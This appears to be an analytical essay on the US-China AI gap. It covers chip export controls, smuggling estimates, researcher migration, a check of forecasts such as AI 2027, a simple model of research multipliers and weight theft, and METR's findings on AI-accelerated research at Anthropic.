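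The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. By these figures, US licensing decisions could change China's supply far more than Huawei can in the same period.

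Smuggling probably supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, though no one can count it directly. Epoch estimated it in two ways. First, it used indictments and press reports to add up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of those come from US prosecutors' case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by their likely sales. The central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, although both methods used some of the same cases.

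Trade data offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

### The November 2026 restrictions

Renting chips abroad has become another large source of computing power for China. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress expects chips rented abroad to grow from a quarter of China's AI compute at the end of 2026 to a third a year later. The institute made that forecast before the restrictions announced on 16 November could take effect.

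Voice of America's Ukrainian service puts the licence threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies at 330 advanced Nvidia chips. This is compatible with the estimate of 750 H100s if the 330 are Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster between neighbouring buildings.

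The threshold is low enough to hinder the training of flagship models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed. At the speed those chips achieved, 750 of them would take more than six months to do the computation for K2 Thinking. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as K2, the same 750 chips would take about 14 months to pretrain it. A lab could still rent small amounts of computing power in many unconnected places and use it to serve customers and run modest experiments, but not to pretrain a flagship model.

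Data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA, so the main effects should appear in 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media companies run. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. In May, the bureau had already closed a loophole by confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

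How long the rule will last is uncertain. The Commerce Department issued it while Trump was on his way to meet Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes technology threats before such meetings. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed earlier action against the data centre company Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

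### Where the researchers are

China has a much better supply of talent than of chips. MacroPolo, a US think tank, examined researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It found that 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. Many of the best Chinese graduates were therefore strengthening American labs.

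Most researchers who leave China stay away. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

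DeepSeek's record suggests that a lab can do well without bringing these people home. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 contributors to its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often just a year. Some prominent researchers have returned, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, and Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance. Such moves can bring valuable experience, but individual cases don't show that the overall flow has reversed.

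The American advantage in recruitment appears to be weakening. Citing Stanford's AI Index, crypto.news (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers entering the United States fell by 89% over seven years and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply a decline of about 45% over the first six years, followed by a much steeper drop that the index attributes partly to visa restrictions. A change of policy could reverse some of that drop. The figures cover researchers from every country, so they do not show how many Chinese researchers stayed at home.

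Chinese labs are using their chips and producing original methods, which suggests that talent is not their main constraint. They may still have too few people with experience of the largest training runs, but that shortage would be partly a result of limited compute, because researchers can hardly get this experience without a very large cluster.

### Do the controls make China stronger?

Opponents of export controls think the chip shortage has made Chinese labs more inventive and given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States, although Nvidia would have profited directly from those sales.

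There is some support for the view that the chip shortage makes Chinese labs more inventive. Latent attention and sparse attention both save memory or computation, and Epoch accepts that a lab with few chips has more reason to gamble on radical savings than one whose failed training run would cost a fortune. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to pursue progress other than raw capability. However, nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with more chips. Their employers evidently don't see the shortage as an advantage, since buyers in China's grey market pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled hardware.

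The argument about domestic chips is stronger. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will hold 86% of a $67 billion home market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Epoch describes a possible feedback loop in which labs that have to use Ascend chips find faults, Huawei fixes them and learns what future models will need, and the better chips attract more labs. Chinese labs may be unusually helpful partners because they already publish much about their designs.

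But Huawei can win most of the Chinese market and still leave the labs short of compute. In one Epoch scenario, China's memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

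## How have forecasts of the gap fared, and what changes if theft is taken out?

If scarce chips hold Chinese labs back, forecasters should have been able to predict roughly how far behind those labs would be. Several made dated predictions, and most had come due by December 2026. They predicted the size of the lag well but were less accurate about what Beijing would do. The predicted theft of model weights cannot be checked yet, because *AI 2027* places it in February 2027.

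### Predictions that can be checked

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described the middle of 2026 in detail. A month later, Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and said the lag was shrinking (*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, 2025). The annual State of AI report predicted in October 2025 that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard within a year. Sentinel, a forecasting group that tracks global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by March 2027.

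| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Four to eight months on most broad measures | Right |
| *AI 2027*: China has about 12% of AI compute in mid-2026 | 8 to 9% at the end of 2025, with a range of 7 to 13% | Probably a little high |
| *AI 2027*: Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | The labs still compete with one another | Wrong so far |
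| Recorded Future: three to six months behind, and shrinking | Under five months at the time; the lag later grew, then shrank | Right on size, partly right on direction |
| State of AI: a Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building websites, but not on the broad indexes | Depends on the leaderboard |
| Sentinel: 73% for a Chinese model at ECI 160 by March 2027 | Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July 2026 | Open |

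*AI 2027* overestimated China's chip supply, forecasting the equivalent of 3 million H100s by mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, and half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add only 0.4 million. China would have had to buy or smuggle the other 0.7 million in six months, slightly more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

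The political forecast, in which Chinese companies pool their AI research and compute, was the least accurate. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release rival models, and Beijing's order to undo the sale of Manus affected who owns the company but gave officials no control over its research. Officials could be running a secret project, but it would need many of the country's best researchers and chips, and the companies' public models have kept improving. The forecast's error affects the rest of the scenario, because without pooled compute DeepCent would have far fewer chips to run a stolen model.

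Recorded Future relied partly on Elo scores, which are ratings based on head-to-head comparisons between models, and such rankings later made Kimi K3 look stronger than it was. But the ECI supports Recorded Future's estimate. R1 alone was enough to keep the Chinese lag below five months in early May 2025. Chinese labs then took up to nine months to match an American record, but the interval later shortened again. Recorded Future also expected Chinese models to outperform American ones at times in some fields, as K3 did, and thought China unlikely to take a sustained lead by 2030.

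Sentinel's 73% looks cautious. American models passed 160 in April 2026, so a Chinese model that got there in March 2027 would be ten or eleven months behind. K3 was 2.7 points short of that, a little over two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Sentinel is therefore in effect giving a 27% chance that Chinese progress will slow sharply, perhaps because of the new chip rules and better defences against distillation.

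*AI 2027* correctly forecast a six-month lag, but that does not confirm its assumptions about theft. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should trail by about 11 months, so something helped Chinese labs stay closer than that. The lag alone cannot show whether it was stolen secrets, distillation or their own efficiency.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, forecasts the gap under two scenarios. If Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China gets nothing comparable to that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. If Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may then gain more from AI than the United States does, because it puts slightly weaker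 models to use faster and sells them cheaply abroad.

Neither scenario involves stolen weights. The outcome depends on chips, distillation and a less-discussed channel, Chinese labs' use of American models as research assistants. Anthropic also expects a compute advantage to compound as better models do more of the research.

Chips alone could roughly produce the low end of the 12 to 24 months. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, and methods are equally good, an 11-fold shortage causes a lag of:

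log 11 / log 12 ≈ 0.97 years

That is just under 12 months. A 24-month lag would require a 144-fold difference in effective compute, so American methods would also have to make each operation about 13 times as productive as it is in China. The high end therefore assumes that China falls behind the US in methods as well as chips.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with the Chinese labs, and the paper asks Washington to promote American AI abroad. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public by November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing of the paper "is no coincidence".

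ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. The criticism has some basis. Anthropic's paper calls talent, data and algorithms "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", but Kimi K2 Thinking outscored Grok 3 with about one eightieth of the training compute. However, the paper also credits Chinese labs with world-class talent and real innovation, and its forecast is specific enough to be proven wrong. If the chip rules of November 2026 and the blocking of distillation both hold and the lag is still around six months in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated the effect of those measures.

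### A small model of the gap

A simple calculation can separate the effect of theft from the rest. It measures progress in months of unaided research, so a lab with a multiplier of 3 makes three months of progress every month. If the leader has multiplier L, the follower has multiplier F and the follower starts G₀ months behind, then after t months:

gap = G₀ + (L − F) × t

Suppose the follower starts six months behind with a multiplier of 1.5, and the leader has a multiplier of 3. After half a year the gap is 6 + (3 − 1.5) × 6 = 15 months. If both have the same multiplier, whether it is 1 or 10, the gap stays at six months.

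This research gap differs from the lag in calendar time. A leader with a multiplier of 3 does in five months the research that would take 15 months without AI. After half a year, the follower would therefore seem to be five months behind, slightly closer than at the start, although the research gap has more than doubled. In this example, the calendar lag falls for four months, to a low of four months, and then starts to rise. Someone who watched only the calendar lag would think during the fall that the follower was catching up, but the lag falls because the follower is passing through stages that the leader went through slowly, before it had AI help.

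The table compares four cases with the same starting gap and the same leader. In the first, the follower has only its own research, its own models and published work. Distillation and the use of American models as research assistants raise its multiplier to 2. If American labs withhold their best models, the follower has only older ones to learn from, and its multiplier is 1.75. If it steals the leader's weights and uses them as well as the leader does, its multiplier is 3. The figures for distillation and withheld models are illustrations, not estimates.

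| Case | Follower's multiplier | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 6 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft or distillation | 1.5 | 15 | 24 | 5 | 8 |
| Distillation continues | 2 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Distillation, but the best US models withheld | 1.75 | 13.5 | 21 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Weights stolen | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The stolen weights produce the same two-month lag as in *AI 2027*, though the scenario reaches that figure in a more complicated way. The weights also go out of date. If the leader's next model raises its multiplier to 6 after half a year and the follower is still using the stolen model, the gap grows by three months every month and reaches 24 months by the end of the year.

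Stealing a better model helps a lab little while AI barely speeds up research, because the model then hardly changes how fast the lab works. The next table shows how much further along the follower would be after half a year with stolen weights.

| Leader's multiplier | Follower's multiplier without theft | Saved, in months of unaided research | Saved, in calendar months of the leader's work |
|---|---|---|---|
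| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 42 | 4.2 |

In the last row, theft saves the follower three and a half years of ordinary research but only about four months on the calendar. The calendar saving can't exceed the six months that have passed. A forecaster who reports only the calendar lag will therefore understate the importance of theft when it matters most.

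The calculation keeps the multipliers constant, but each better model should raise them, so a real lead would grow faster than linearly. It counts only progress from research into methods, not from adding compute. It also ignores what a thief could do with a stolen model besides research, such as hacking, which could matter even at a multiplier of 1.

The most important omission is the shortage of chips. A month of unaided research probably achieves less in a lab that can run fewer experiments. If the follower's month is worth 0.7 of the leader's, the gap grows by 3 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9 months every month even after the theft, and reaches 11.4 months after half a year. Stolen weights alone would then not let the follower keep pace. But the lag has shown no lasting growth since 2023, and AI contributed little to research for most of that time. Chinese labs must therefore have made up for their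 missing chips in some other way, possibly through leaked or distilled knowledge.

### How far the multipliers have diverged

For most of 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up research less than in *AI 2027*, which gave OpenBrain a research multiplier of 1.5 by the middle of the year. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found events moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's estimate, the research speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted.

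AI Futures Project still moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* concerns the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began using reported gains in programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue as further evidence.

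A larger revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

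Anthropic had been more cautious, though the numbers are closer than they sound. It wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

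In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's result into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the team's most aggressive forecast, gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. The team now expects an AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows down. It considers the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but that depends on how the figures are converted. In the scenario, about half of progress comes from algorithms, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of about 2.4. The scenario reaches that multiplier around the end of 2026, which would put Anthropic roughly on schedule.

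There are good reasons to doubt that the 1.7 describes the whole frontier well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 on the main benchmark measure to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the length of task AI can complete there grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests imply. His article contains little or no Anthropic data, so both findings could be right about different companies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of a fully automated researcher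 in 2027 below 50%.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

METR studied only Anthropic, so any multiplier for a Chinese lab is a guess. Lifland and colleagues test their model with an AI speed-up of 1.2 at Anthropic in May. A Chinese lab six months behind might have had about the same speed-up in November. With the leader at 1.7, the gap would then grow by half a month every month, or three months in half a year. METR's range makes this very uncertain. If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, a total speed-up of 1.3 implies an AI speed-up of about 1.2 and almost no growth in the gap. A total of 3 implies an AI speed-up of about 2.4 and seven months of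 growth. Stolen weights may therefore already save a Chinese lab anywhere from almost no time to several months.

*AI 2027* focuses on the theft of weights, but the November update shifts the emphasis to the theft of training recipes. If an American lab soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, Lifland and colleagues think it likely that China could steal the recipe for training it, and possible that China could steal the weights too. In the small model, a complete recipe would help the follower even more than the weights. Suppose the follower acquires all the leader's methods at once and needs three months to train its own copy. During that time the leader, at a multiplier of 3, gains nine months of progress and the follower gains 4.5. Once the copy is ready, both work at the same speed and the gap stays at 4.5 months, compared with six after stealing only the weights. But the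 follower needs enough chips for a frontier training run, and it might also need engineering knowledge that the recipe does not contain.

### When American labs withhold their best models

The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were not public, so other labs could not distil them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic had earlier limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

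Withholding a model slows a follower that depends on distillation, but it also makes the follower look closer than it is. In the table above, the calendar lag in the withheld case is 4.5 months after half a year. If the leader publishes each model three months after finishing it, a comparison of public models will show a lag of 1.5 months. The public lag could therefore shrink while the true gap grows. Chinese labs could make the gap look larger than it is by withholding their own best models, which Anthropic says they are starting to do.

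Theft also becomes more tempting when American labs withhold their best models. In the example, stolen weights then save the follower 7.5 months of unaided research in half a year, compared with six months if distillation continues. A lab that keeps a model to itself therefore needs better security than one that sells access to it. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model that OpenBrain has not released.

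Companies can withhold methods as well. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reports. He acknowledged that the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position. Outsiders can infer from it that the company thinks its lead rests partly on methods a competent rival could copy if it knew them.

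### What a forecast should state separately

Two forecasters can both predict a six-month lag for different reasons. One may expect Chinese labs to have plenty of chips and no access to American secrets, while the other may expect few chips and constant leaks. Better security at American labs would change only the second forecast, so a forecast needs at least five separate figures.

| Figure | What to specify | What goes wrong without it |
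|---|---|---|
| Lag | The index, the date, and whether unreleased models count | A wave of withheld models looks like China catching up |
| Compute | The national total and the share of the largest single project | The forecast quietly assumes that China pools its chips |
| Leakage | The months saved by each route, such as distillation, hiring and stolen secrets | "Theft" covers everything from reading papers to espionage |
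| Multiplier | One value for each side, for algorithms alone or for all progress | A constant calendar lag hides a growing gap in research |
| Security | The chance that someone steals the weights or the recipe within a given period | A single plot event determines the whole forecast |

A forecast should keep the chance of theft separate from the estimate of the gap, even when the forecaster is unsure of that chance. Suppose distillation continues and there is a 20% chance that China steals the leader's weights at the start of the half-year. The forecaster expects a gap of six months at the end if the theft happens and 12 if it doesn't, which average to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.8 months. A government deciding whether it has time to pause for safety testing needs to know that the gap will probably be about 12 months but might be only six.
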